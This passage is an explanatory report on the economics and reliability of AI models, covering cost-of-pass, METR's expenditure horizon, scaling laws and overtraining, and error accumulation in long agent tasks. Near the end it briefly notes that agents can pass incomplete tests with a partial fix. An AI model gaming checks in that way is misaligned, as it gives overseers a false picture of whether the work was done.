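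Lowering the price of an existing score favours distillation, small models trained for longer, and designs that use only part of the model for each token. Setting records favours large models and long reasoning. A company can do both by setting a record with an expensive model and then offering most of its ability for less, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and then Opus 5, which it offered at half the price.

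### Agents against people

Cost-of-pass needs a clear line between success and failure, but much engineering work has no such line. A team that makes a program 3% faster could always try for 4%. For problems like this, METR proposed the expenditure horizon in July 2026:

the largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

Here s_A is the agent's result and s_H is the result a person would get with the same budget. The measure relies on the common pattern that agents outperform people on small budgets but stop finding improvements sooner.

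METR tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality in the least time. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. METR then ran six agents, starting from a record of about 86 seconds set in March 2026.

After more than $10,000 of spending, the estimated horizons were between $0 and $3,000. At $2,500 for each 1%, a horizon of $3,000 corresponds to an improvement of 1.2%, or about one second. The apparent gains by agents using GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested the final programs, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. Stronger models have come out since, so these results may understate what agents can do.

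The horizon includes the cost of experiments as well as tokens or labour. Experiments accounted for around 70–90% of spending in most runs, partly because METR gave the agents constant access to 32 powerful chips. An agent that planned its experiments better could look much cheaper, which a count of tokens alone would not show. But METR thinks the horizon itself would change little, because the agents' progress had levelled off.

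Running an agent with a $3,000 horizon ten times would not necessarily give a company $30,000 worth of human work. If the agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, later runs will have fewer left to find. The measure also leaves out people and agents working together, and it stops working if agents outperform people at every budget. METR suggests that the ratio of human cost to agent cost for the same result would still be useful in that case.

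### The cost of evaluation

Better cost measures require more data, because a curve of performance against cost needs results at several budgets and a reliable success rate needs repeated attempts. Kapoor and colleagues' *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or less than $2 per run. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that running everything eight times to measure reliability would bring the total to about $320,000.

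Some benchmarks are expensive to run even on one model. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine learning papers, costs about $9,500 per evaluation. The SmolLM3 team ran more than 100 trials while designing its model, and testing 100 versions on PaperBench would cost about $950,000. A team with an ordinary budget therefore has to make most of its decisions using cheaper tests.

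Researchers have found ways to run older benchmarks made up of separate questions with much less computing. One study cut the computing needed for a large collection of them by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For agent benchmarks, the best comparable reduction is only a factor of 2 to 3.5, because each task involves a long run whose result varies.

High costs can keep universities and other independent evaluators from checking developers' results. Cottier estimates that thorough testing of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year, but the same capabilities will soon become cheap enough for many people to use. He points out that waiting for the price to fall is risky, because evaluators may learn what a model can do only after it is in wide use.

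### Why ARIA kept a cost target

Research funders also have to choose between cost and technical measures. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up its Scaling Compute programme to make training large AI models 1,000 times cheaper. Within a year, the target looked out of date. It covered only pretraining, but developers of reasoning models had also improved results by using more computation during inference. The Chinese company DeepSeek had meanwhile found much more efficient ways to train large models.

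*Moving Targets in AI* (Bramhavar, 2025) reports that ARIA asked its 12 research teams whether to replace the cost target with a standard hardware measure, such as operations per second per watt. A hardware measure would not change whenever AI developers adopted a new training method. The teams overwhelmingly preferred to keep cost. They argued that hardware specifications always miss something important, and that cost, if it includes everything, does more than any other single measure to determine whether people adopt a technology.

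For example, a chip could perform twice as many operations per watt without training a model any faster if it spent most of its time waiting for data. *AI Agents That Matter* describes a similar case in software. The French company Mistral promoted a model with a chart that used the number of active parameters, those used for each token, as a stand-in for cost. On that chart, Mistral's earlier model Mixtral 8x7B appeared to cost about the same as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral.

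Cost has a weakness as a research target because prices can change when the technology does not. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend dollars for customers choosing a product, and steadier measures such as training computation for scientists comparing methods. ARIA's position was closer to the customer's because it wanted its inventions to reach the market. To keep its cost target meaningful, it decided to fund a team that would run a few leading AI models on the latest commercial hardware and publish the costs every quarter, from May 2025 until the programme ends in autumn 2027.

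## How does the cost of running a model change how it is trained?

ARIA's original cost target covered only pretraining, which a developer pays for once, while inference costs money for as long as people use the model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites a Google report that inference took 60% of the company's machine learning energy between 2019 and 2021, and a Meta report that put the share at 65% for its language model in 2022. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply (*The Epoch Brief*, June 2026).

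A developer that expects heavy use can often save money by training a smaller model on more data, because a smaller model needs fewer operations to process each token. A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token, since each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about 4N operations per token. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations, and inference on T tokens takes about 2NT.

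### The Chinchilla result

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked which combination of N and D gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other two terms are the added loss from having a finite model and finite data. When 6ND is fixed, a larger model must train on fewer tokens, so reducing one of these terms increases the other.

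Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D) should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a developer should use about 3.2 times as many of each. Earlier work by Jared Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.5 times as many parameters and only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the learning rate schedule. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, which made training on less data look less effective than it was.

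To test the result, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as its earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion and trained on 1.4 trillion. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, and its score of 67.5% on MMLU was more than seven points higher than Gopher's.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the ratio is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that a smaller model is cheaper to run, but treated this as an extra benefit and left it out of their calculation.

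### Adding inference to the objective

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, reversed the problem. They fixed the loss and looked for the N and D that minimise the total cost,

6ND + 2NT

where T is the number of tokens the model will process in its lifetime.

Making the model 1% smaller saves 1% of both the training bill and the inference bill. The developer then needs more data to keep the loss the same, but extra data raises only the training bill. It pays to keep shrinking the model until the saving and the extra cost are equal, which happens when

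(αA / N^α) / (βB / D^β) = 1 + T / (3D)

The left side is the percentage of extra data needed to make up for a model that is 1% smaller. The right side is the total cost of training and running the model divided by the cost of training it. If nobody uses the model, T is 0 and the right side is 1, which gives the Chinchilla optimum. As T grows, the right side increases, and the developer needs a smaller model (N) and more training data (D) to match it.

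This equation has no simple solution for N and D, so Sardana and colleagues solved the problem numerically. A developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model, and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens, could cut total operations by 17% by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. To match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data, which cuts total operations by 28%. Light use changes the best model size only slightly, and with 100 billion tokens of use, the best replacement for a 7-billion-parameter model has 6 billion parameters.

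Training a model past the Chinchilla optimum in this way is called overtraining. The name is misleading because the model usually keeps improving. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the loss was still falling at the highest ratio. They trained only their smallest model, with 150 million parameters, at that ratio, and used at most 1,000 tokens per parameter for the others.

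### A worked example

The table shows the computation that two models require, in units of 10^24 operations. One has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, like Chinchilla, and the other has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion, like Meta's Llama 3 8B. For illustration, we assume that they are equally good and that each processes 10 trillion tokens in use.

| Model | Training | Inference | Total |
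|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.59 | 1.40 | 1.99 |
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.88 |

The smaller model costs 22% more to train but 56% less in total over its lifetime. It makes up for its extra training cost after about 1.1 trillion tokens of use. A laboratory judged by training cost would still choose the larger model.

The assumption of equal quality is roughly consistent with the original Chinchilla formula, which predicts a loss of 1.94 for the larger model and 1.95 for the smaller. By the same formula, the smaller model would need about 26 trillion training tokens to match the larger one exactly, which would raise its total cost to 1.40. A model with 16 billion parameters and 6 trillion training tokens would match the larger model at a total cost of about 0.90. At this level of use, the optimal model therefore has more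 than 8 billion parameters.

Sardana and colleagues also found that formulas fitted to ordinary training runs overestimate how much extra data helps when the ratio of training data to model size is very high. With the coefficients they fitted to all their own runs, the predicted losses are 1.99 for the larger model and 2.10 for the smaller, so the two would not be equally good. The direction of the argument is the same under either fit, but the best model size depends heavily on an uncertain formula.

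### Choosing the number of attempts too

The calculation so far assumes that the model processes a fixed number of tokens in use. But a developer can also run the model several times on the same question, and a smaller model can make more attempts for the same money. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) chose the model size, the amount of training data and the number of attempts together. They call the resulting formulas Train-to-Test scaling laws.

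Their measure of success is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a large model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt and the budget allows two attempts, its pass@2 is 75%. The same budget allows 20 attempts by a model a tenth of the size, whose pass@20 is 88% even if each attempt has only a 10% chance of success.

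Roberts and colleagues set separate budgets for training and inference:

6ND ≤ training budget, and 2Nk ≤ inference budget

They predicted performance in two ways. One adds a term for the number of attempts to the Chinchilla formula:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + G / k^γ

One formula predicts the loss, which here is the average of −log pass@k. The other predicts pass@k directly and allows for some questions being harder than others. Without this allowance, it would overestimate the benefit of extra attempts, because they don't help with questions a model never gets right.

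The team fitted the formulas to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Of these, 85 came from an earlier study of Chinchilla scaling, and the team trained the other 21, which were overtrained, to check its predictions. Formulas fitted only to the 85 existing models predicted the new models' results with an average error of 2.8% for the loss version and 8.4% for the accuracy version. Both versions were somewhat too optimistic.

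The table compares the best overtrained model with the Chinchilla-optimal one on each of the eight tasks, under the same training and inference budgets. The team used GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to write the questions for the last four tasks.

| Task | Best overtrained (pass@k) | Chinchilla-optimal (pass@k) |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA: predict the last word of a passage | 49.9% | 27.3% |
| OpenBookQA: combine science facts with common knowledge | 1.4% | 0.3% |
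| SciQ: science questions with a supporting passage | 1.2% | 0.22% |
| ARC-Easy: elementary science questions | 0.14% | 0.07% |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% | 5.8% |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Everyday cause and effect | 8.1% | 1.4% |
| Spatial reasoning | 6.0% | 1.1% |

The overtrained model did better in every comparison. On six tasks it had 37 million parameters, or about 3,100 tokens per parameter at this training budget. The inference budget allowed it 27 attempts, while a model with 901 million parameters got one. With a single attempt each, the larger model would probably have done better, so the advantage depends on giving credit if any attempt is correct. Neither pass@k nor cost-of-pass counts the work of checking answers. The team also calculated pass@k from the probability each model gave to the correct answer, without generating and grading attempts.

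Following the Chinchilla rule sometimes made results worse as the training budget grew, because the rule recommended a larger model, which could make fewer attempts within a fixed inference budget.

Post-training slightly reduced the best amount of overtraining but did not reverse the result. Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned all the models in two ways on the three tasks that had training questions, and the best overtrained model won all six comparisons. When fine-tuned only on the answers, for example, it scored 66.8% on SciQ, against 57.6% for the comparison model. They link the reduction to earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

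These experiments didn't include reinforcement learning, which has become a large part of post-training. The largest training run used 2.56 × 10^19 operations, and the team extended its forecasts to 10^25, almost 400,000 times as many. The result is good evidence that the number of attempts should affect how a small model is trained, but weak evidence about the right ratio for a leading model.

### Tokens per parameter in open models

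Developers of open-weight models often publish a model's size and the amount of data it was trained on. Many of these models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few. Reflection's Beam, for example, has 256 experts in most layers and uses eight for each token, so only 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters are active for any one token.

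The figures below come from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Figures for the other models come from developers' statements collected in Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* and the *synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026). The ratios are rounded.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
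|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 |
| Qwen3 32B (2025) | 32 billion | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Qwen3 235B (2025) | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 150 | 1,600 |
| GLM-5 (2026) | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 38 | 710 |
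| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 552 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 82 | 2,800 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B (2026) | 8 billion | 8 billion | 10.5 trillion | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| LLM-jp-4 32B (2026) | 32 billion | 3 billion | 10.5 trillion | 330 | 3,500 |
| Beam (2026) | 501 billion | 23 billion | 23.8 trillion | 47 | 1,000 |

DeepSeek's total leaves out another 196 billion parameters in a separate memory component, and its training data includes images.

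Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that training data per active parameter had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, reaching about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio, or roughly 400 tokens per active parameter, in recent models. All the 2026 models in the table exceed that level.

Developers train models on many tokens per parameter at least partly to make inference cheaper. Sardana and colleagues note that Meta gave this as a motive for the first LLaMA models, and DeepSeek says its new model is an attempt to lower deployment costs. But developers don't seem to calculate the ratios precisely. Alibaba trained every size of Qwen3 on the same 36 trillion tokens, which gives the 0.6-billion-parameter version 60,000 tokens per parameter. It may simply have used all the data it had prepared. Google varied the amount for Gemma 3, using 14 trillion tokens for the 27-billion-parameter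 model and 2 trillion for the 1-billion-parameter one.

### Scarce data

Sardana and colleagues assumed that developers have as much data as they need. A 70-billion-parameter model trained at Llama 3 8B's ratio of tokens to parameters would need about 131 trillion tokens. Reflection had 13.7 trillion unique tokens for Beam, so it repeated some of them to reach 23.8 trillion, using its code about 2.3 times on average and its science and technical text about 2.1 times. Repeating data helps up to a point, but a model generally learns less from a second pass over text than from new text of the same quality.

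Data scarcity also affects the small trials that guide a laboratory's choices. A small model trains on fewer tokens, so it may not need to repeat a small, high-quality dataset. The dataset can then look better in the trial than it would in a full run that has to repeat it. Reflection therefore reduced each trial model's data in proportion to its training length, which kept the number of repeats about the same.

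Its trials kept the number of tokens per active parameter constant. The team judged a change mainly by how much training compute it saved in reaching a given loss, and generally ignored differences of less than 5%. A developer can therefore still aim to minimize training compute in many design decisions, even when it overtrains the final model.

### Sparse models and other running costs

In a mixture-of-experts model, the number of operations depends mainly on the active parameters, but quality also depends on the total. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) compared formulas for predicting the loss of such models. One that used only active parameters had a goodness of fit of 0.641, where 1 is perfect, and adding total parameters raised it to 0.979. A single parameter count, N, can't represent both cost and quality,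 so the Chinchilla formula doesn't give the best ratio of training tokens to parameters for these models. Developers can make inference cheaper by reducing the active parameters without shrinking the whole model, but they still need enough memory to store every parameter.

The approximation of 2N operations per token leaves out the computation for attention, which grows with the length of the text, and the memory needed to store information about earlier tokens. Both matter for agents, which may read long files and tool outputs before writing a short reply. DeepSeek designed V4.1-Flash with both in mind. The model activates 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. For attention over the whole text, it keeps 890 bytes per token in the chip's fast memory, about a quarter as much as its predecessor. A developer that only chose the best N and D would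 miss reductions like these.

Reinforcement learning complicates the calculation further, because the model has to generate its own attempts during training. Reflection pretrained Beam in under four weeks on 6,144 chips, then ran reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500 chips of the same type. The second stage used more chip time than the first, but 6ND doesn't count any of it. Reinforcement learning therefore also gives developers a reason to make a model cheap to run before it has any users.

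### Undisclosed designs

Overtraining is hardest to measure in the most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the number of parameters or training tokens for their leading models, so outsiders can't calculate the ratio of tokens to parameters. Even some companies that release a model's parameters don't disclose how much data they trained it on, as with Mistral Large 2. Developers of closed models have the same financial reason to overtrain, and probably better forecasts of demand. But they could also train a very large model and distil it into a cheaper one, so outsiders can't tell from a low price alone which they did.

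## Do the incentives favour systems that need every output to be right?

Roberts and colleagues' case for small, heavily trained models rests on counting a question as solved if any one of many attempts is right. AI agents often have less room for error. If an agent takes 20 steps to book a flight and enters the wrong date in the third, the other 19 may be useless. A system depends on output fidelity to the extent that it needs each intermediate output to be right in order to succeed.

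A score that counts only finished tasks rewards accurate steps without necessarily favouring systems that fail when a step is wrong. A developer can get an agent through a long task by reducing its mistakes or by catching and repairing them, and either approach raises the score.

### How small errors limit long tasks

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and can't repair a mistake. It completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to a required success rate s and solving for n gives

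n = ln(s) / ln(p)

The table shows how many steps the agent can complete at three success rates.

| Accuracy per step | 50% success | 90% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

When errors are rare, cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets a system complete tasks about ten times as long. On a benchmark of single steps, the same cut would raise a system's accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of only 0.9 points.

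Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to explain why progress can look slow on short tests and fast on long tasks. To double the length of task it can complete, a model must halve its error rate, and each halving adds less to its score on short tests, which rises from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%. They argue that task length may be a better guide to economic value, since employers usually pay people for their time.

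The task in their experiment required almost no planning or knowledge. The model received a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The team tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models without letting them reason before answering. All but the smallest got the first step right almost every time, but even the best model's chance of making no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task needed no extra knowledge.

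Reasoning helped a lot. The team then gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to 99.99% accuracy per step and Claude's to 99.95%, a gap that would hardly show on an ordinary benchmark. These are 2025 models, and in practice an agent could write a short program to do the sum. The experiment is still useful because many steps in real work, such as deciding which of two emails is relevant, are hard to automate with a program.

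### Do errors occur independently?

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that one error doesn't make another more likely. Sinha and colleagues found that both assumptions can fail. They rewrote a model's conversation history so that a chosen share of its earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was on that turn, and this held even for very large models. Because the researchers planted the errors themselves, the result is evidence that earlier errors cause later ones. One likely reason is that pretraining teaches a model to continue text consistently with what came before, including any mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

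*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tracked accuracy within 10,664 runs by nine mostly older models on four artificial tasks, such as keeping several account balances up to date. In long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Earlier mistakes may explain some of this fall, since one wrong balance can make later ones wrong. Even so, a constant error rate described the decline in success better than the two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

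The other cases include some sudden collapses. In one task, the agent followed a hidden chain by looking up each point to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with two or four steps and succeeded 87% of the time with eight, but only 13% of the time with 16. At a constant error rate, 87% over eight steps would imply 76% over 16. The percentages are consistent with only about 15 runs at each length, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. A developer who tested only short chains would not have discovered it.

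In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open-weight models in 23,392 runs on 396 tasks that were more realistic, covering programming, web research and document processing. With a standard agent setup, average success fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks that take two hours or more.

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster with task length than independent errors would predict, and they infer that errors are correlated. They treat a long task, which takes a person 30 minutes to two hours, as equivalent to about four short ones. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so if its errors were independent it should succeed on 0.758⁴, or 33%, of long ones. It succeeded on only 22.2%. But the same calculation underestimates success on long tasks for eight of the ten models. For DeepSeek V3, it predicts 74%, and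 the model scored 84.8%. The study therefore gives little support to the claim that success generally falls faster than independent errors would predict.

The time a task takes a person is also a poor measure of how many steps an agent needs. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions by an agent, while a programming task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in programming but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

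In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the link between errors more directly. They studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use through a command line, and biological data analysis. People marked the first mistake in each run, and the software and computer-use runs also had a label for every step. In software, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

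Part of this jump would appear even if no mistake caused another, because a hard task produces mistakes throughout. But clustering can make error-free runs more common. With the software error rates, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, 25% of runs of 28 steps, the average length, would contain none. With clustering, the share is 0.97²⁸, or 43%, because more of the errors fall in the same runs.

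The success of a long run therefore depends heavily on how often the agent makes a first mistake and whether it recovers. Software agents solved the task in 72% of the runs in which they had made a mistake, while computer-use agents did so in only 19%. Software agents usually failed to notice the mistake themselves, but failing tests and error messages exposed it. Computer-use agents noticed their mistakes more often but had less feedback to help them find a working fix.

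These rates let us roughly compare the gains from accuracy and recovery. In the 28-step example, an agent that never recovers succeeds 43% of the time. Halving its error rate after correct steps raises its success rate to 66%. Keeping the original error rate but adding a 72% chance of recovery raises its success rate to 84%. The calculation leaves out differences between tasks, but it shows how a developer could gain more from better feedback than from more accurate steps.

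### One success, or success every time

The measures that developers report differ in how much they reward consistency. Pass@k needs only one success, which is why a model that fails nine times in ten can still score 88% over 20 attempts. Under pass^k, all k attempts must succeed. If attempts are independent,

pass^k = pᵏ

and a model that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. A developer could raise pass@k by making a model try more varied approaches, and lower pass^k in the process.

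Real attempts at the same task are not independent. Khanal and colleagues cite results for GPT-4o on τ-bench, which tests agents on simulated customers. The model succeeded on 61% of single attempts at retail tasks, and on all eight attempts 25% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, it would have succeeded on all eight only 2% of the time. The model evidently solved some tasks almost every time and failed others often. A model with a 61% chance on every task would get the same single-attempt score, so that score alone can't be used to tell the two apart.

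An average score can also hide rare but complete failures. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports ten runs by GPT-5 on a task with several kinds of injected fault. Six runs were perfect, three scored 0.81 and one scored zero. GPT-5 ranked third of eight models by mean score but had the largest reliability gap.

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds in half its attempts. METR fits a curve of success rate against task length and finds where the curve crosses 50%. In 2025 METR found that this horizon was doubling about every seven months. Under the constant-error formula, a model with a ten-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of 3.2 hours at 80% and about nine minutes at 99%. The real ratios may differ, but a long horizon at 50% doesn't mean a person could safely leave the model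 alone for that long.

The time horizon rewards accurate steps because agents that make fewer mistakes can complete longer tasks. But an agent that makes 20 mistakes and fixes them all still gets full credit, so the measure doesn't specifically favour systems that need every output to be right.

Google has recently made consistency an explicit target. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related versions. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and 100% when one success in four was enough. They averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and related versions. Across all 18 models, the gap between the best-case and consistent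 scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

The team kept an initial question only if at least one of five test models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and reviewers also looked for failures that would seem absurd. These figures therefore don't estimate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions. Comparing the scores is more informative, because they all come from the same questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with it than with text. A laboratory that adopted this test as a research objective would therefore have a reason to improve how its models read images, instead of just having them reason for longer. Google has put the results on a public leaderboard, and *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) also announced a competition to test reliability.

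Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) take a broader approach in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, using 12 measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, running each task five times. The tasks came from τ-bench and GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. Accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models coped well when a tool failed, but rewording a request could still change the result.

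Part of the slow improvement may come from how the team defined consistency. For a task with success rate p over repeated runs, the score is

(2p − 1)²

which is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A model that goes from failing all five runs to succeeding in four drops from 1 to 0.36, even though it has become far more useful. Rabanser and colleagues chose this deliberately, to separate consistency from accuracy. But a developer that used only this measure could improve it by making a model fail hard tasks every time. For that reason pass^k seems a better research objective, since it rewards only consistent success.

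### Competing on length and nines

Engineers often describe reliability in nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. The number of nines is −log₁₀ of the error rate and has no upper limit. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines how such measures affect competition between a developer whose spending on compute grows exponentially and one whose spending stays fixed. Both developers benefit from better chips and algorithms.

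On any measure with an upper limit, such as a benchmark scored from 0% to 100%, the gap between leader and follower eventually closes, because the leader nears the limit first and has little room left to improve while the follower catches up. The gap can last if the measure has no limit. Under mild conditions on how the measure grows, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is the compute used in training.

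Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with two software engineers. The first checks an agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right within that interval. The success rate can't exceed 100%, so over time a cheap model becomes nearly as useful to this engineer as an expensive one. The second wants the longest task an agent can complete without supervision, at some acceptable error rate. That length is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate per step, so it can keep growing, and the expensive model remains more useful to this engineer.

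The companies that can spend the most on training therefore have a reason to compete on long unsupervised tasks, where an advantage in accuracy lasts. However, this argument is about the long run, and convergence could take many years even on a bounded measure. It also leaves out contests in which the best model wins the whole contract, so that even a tiny lead can be valuable.

Longer tasks may also change how developers train agents. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, found that a single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks grow longer, because it doesn't show which of perhaps hundreds of steps went wrong. Researchers have responded by scoring individual steps, in both training and evaluation. Step-level rewards directly encourage accurate intermediate outputs, whereas an agent rewarded only for the final result gets the same reward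 whether it made no errors or corrected them along the way.

Step-level rewards have their own risk. *The Horizon Gap* warns that the scores used to train agents and those used to evaluate them may rest on the same mistaken assumptions about what counts as progress. For example, both might penalise a failed experiment that taught the agent something useful.

### What a checker is worth

Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate through pretraining alone would take about 90 times as much training compute, if loss falls with compute as it did in the Chinchilla study. At that rate, cutting errors tenfold, for example from 1% to 0.1%, would take roughly three million times as much. Developers can improve accuracy with less compute in other ways, including reinforcement learning and better data, but the estimate explains why catching errors afterwards is appealing.

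Suppose an agent is doing a 100-step task and a checker examines each step. If the checker finds an error, the agent retries that step. The table shows the chance of finishing the task correctly, assuming that the checker never rejects a correct step, each retry is independent, and mistakes are easy to undo.

| Accuracy per step | No checker | Checker catches 90% of errors | Checker catches 99% of errors |
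|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Below 0.01% | 33% | 89% |
| 99% | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

Adding a checker that catches 90% of errors helps about as much as cutting the model's error rate tenfold. With such a checker, even a model that gets one step in ten wrong usually finishes its task. A laboratory judged by cost per finished task would choose whichever improvement was cheaper.

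Rahman and colleagues show that a small checker can help a large agent. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters, called Scout, to judge the steps in a run, then used it to choose among several complete attempts at each task. On Terminal-Bench, success rose from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%. The gains were smaller on SWE-bench Verified, from 75.6% to 78.0%, and on the biology benchmark BixBench, from 50.1% to 53.2%. The method required the agent to make five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task and 16 at each BixBench task.

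General-purpose models were much worse at finding errors. The best of six leading models found the first mistake in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. A checker this weak would provide little of the benefit in the table, although deciding whether a run failed is easier than finding where it first went wrong.

A model's check of its own work is less dependable than an independent test. *The Horizon Gap* cites research showing that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning without outside feedback. In the running-total experiment, Sinha and colleagues found that asking models to verify their answers did not fully remove the effect of earlier errors, and majority voting helped only slightly. Voting works best when errors differ between attempts, because if a model misreads the same sentence every time, more votes make the wrong answer look more certain.

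A checker also has to be accurate, so using one moves the need for correct outputs to another part of the system. If tests are incomplete, as in some of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that OpenAI audited, an agent can pass with a partial fix. Formal mathematics has much stronger checkers. Kelly and colleagues mention a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which software checks every step of a proof. The finished proof must be completely correct, but the search for it can include any number of failed attempts.

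### Which work rewards accuracy, and which tolerates errors?

Current incentives favour systems that tolerate errors when software can check a result cheaply and a failed attempt does no lasting harm. Much of programming meets both conditions, as do formal proofs and searches such as the autoresearch loop, which restores the old code whenever an experiment fails. Cost-of-pass favours cheap, unreliable models most in this kind of work.

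Accuracy matters more when an agent acts before anyone can check its work. Rabanser and colleagues recorded wrong charges and refunds as the most common violations in τ-bench. A company can correct a wrong refund only if somebody notices it, and by then the customer may have spent the money. Work such as data analysis is also hard to check, because a wrong conclusion may produce no error message.

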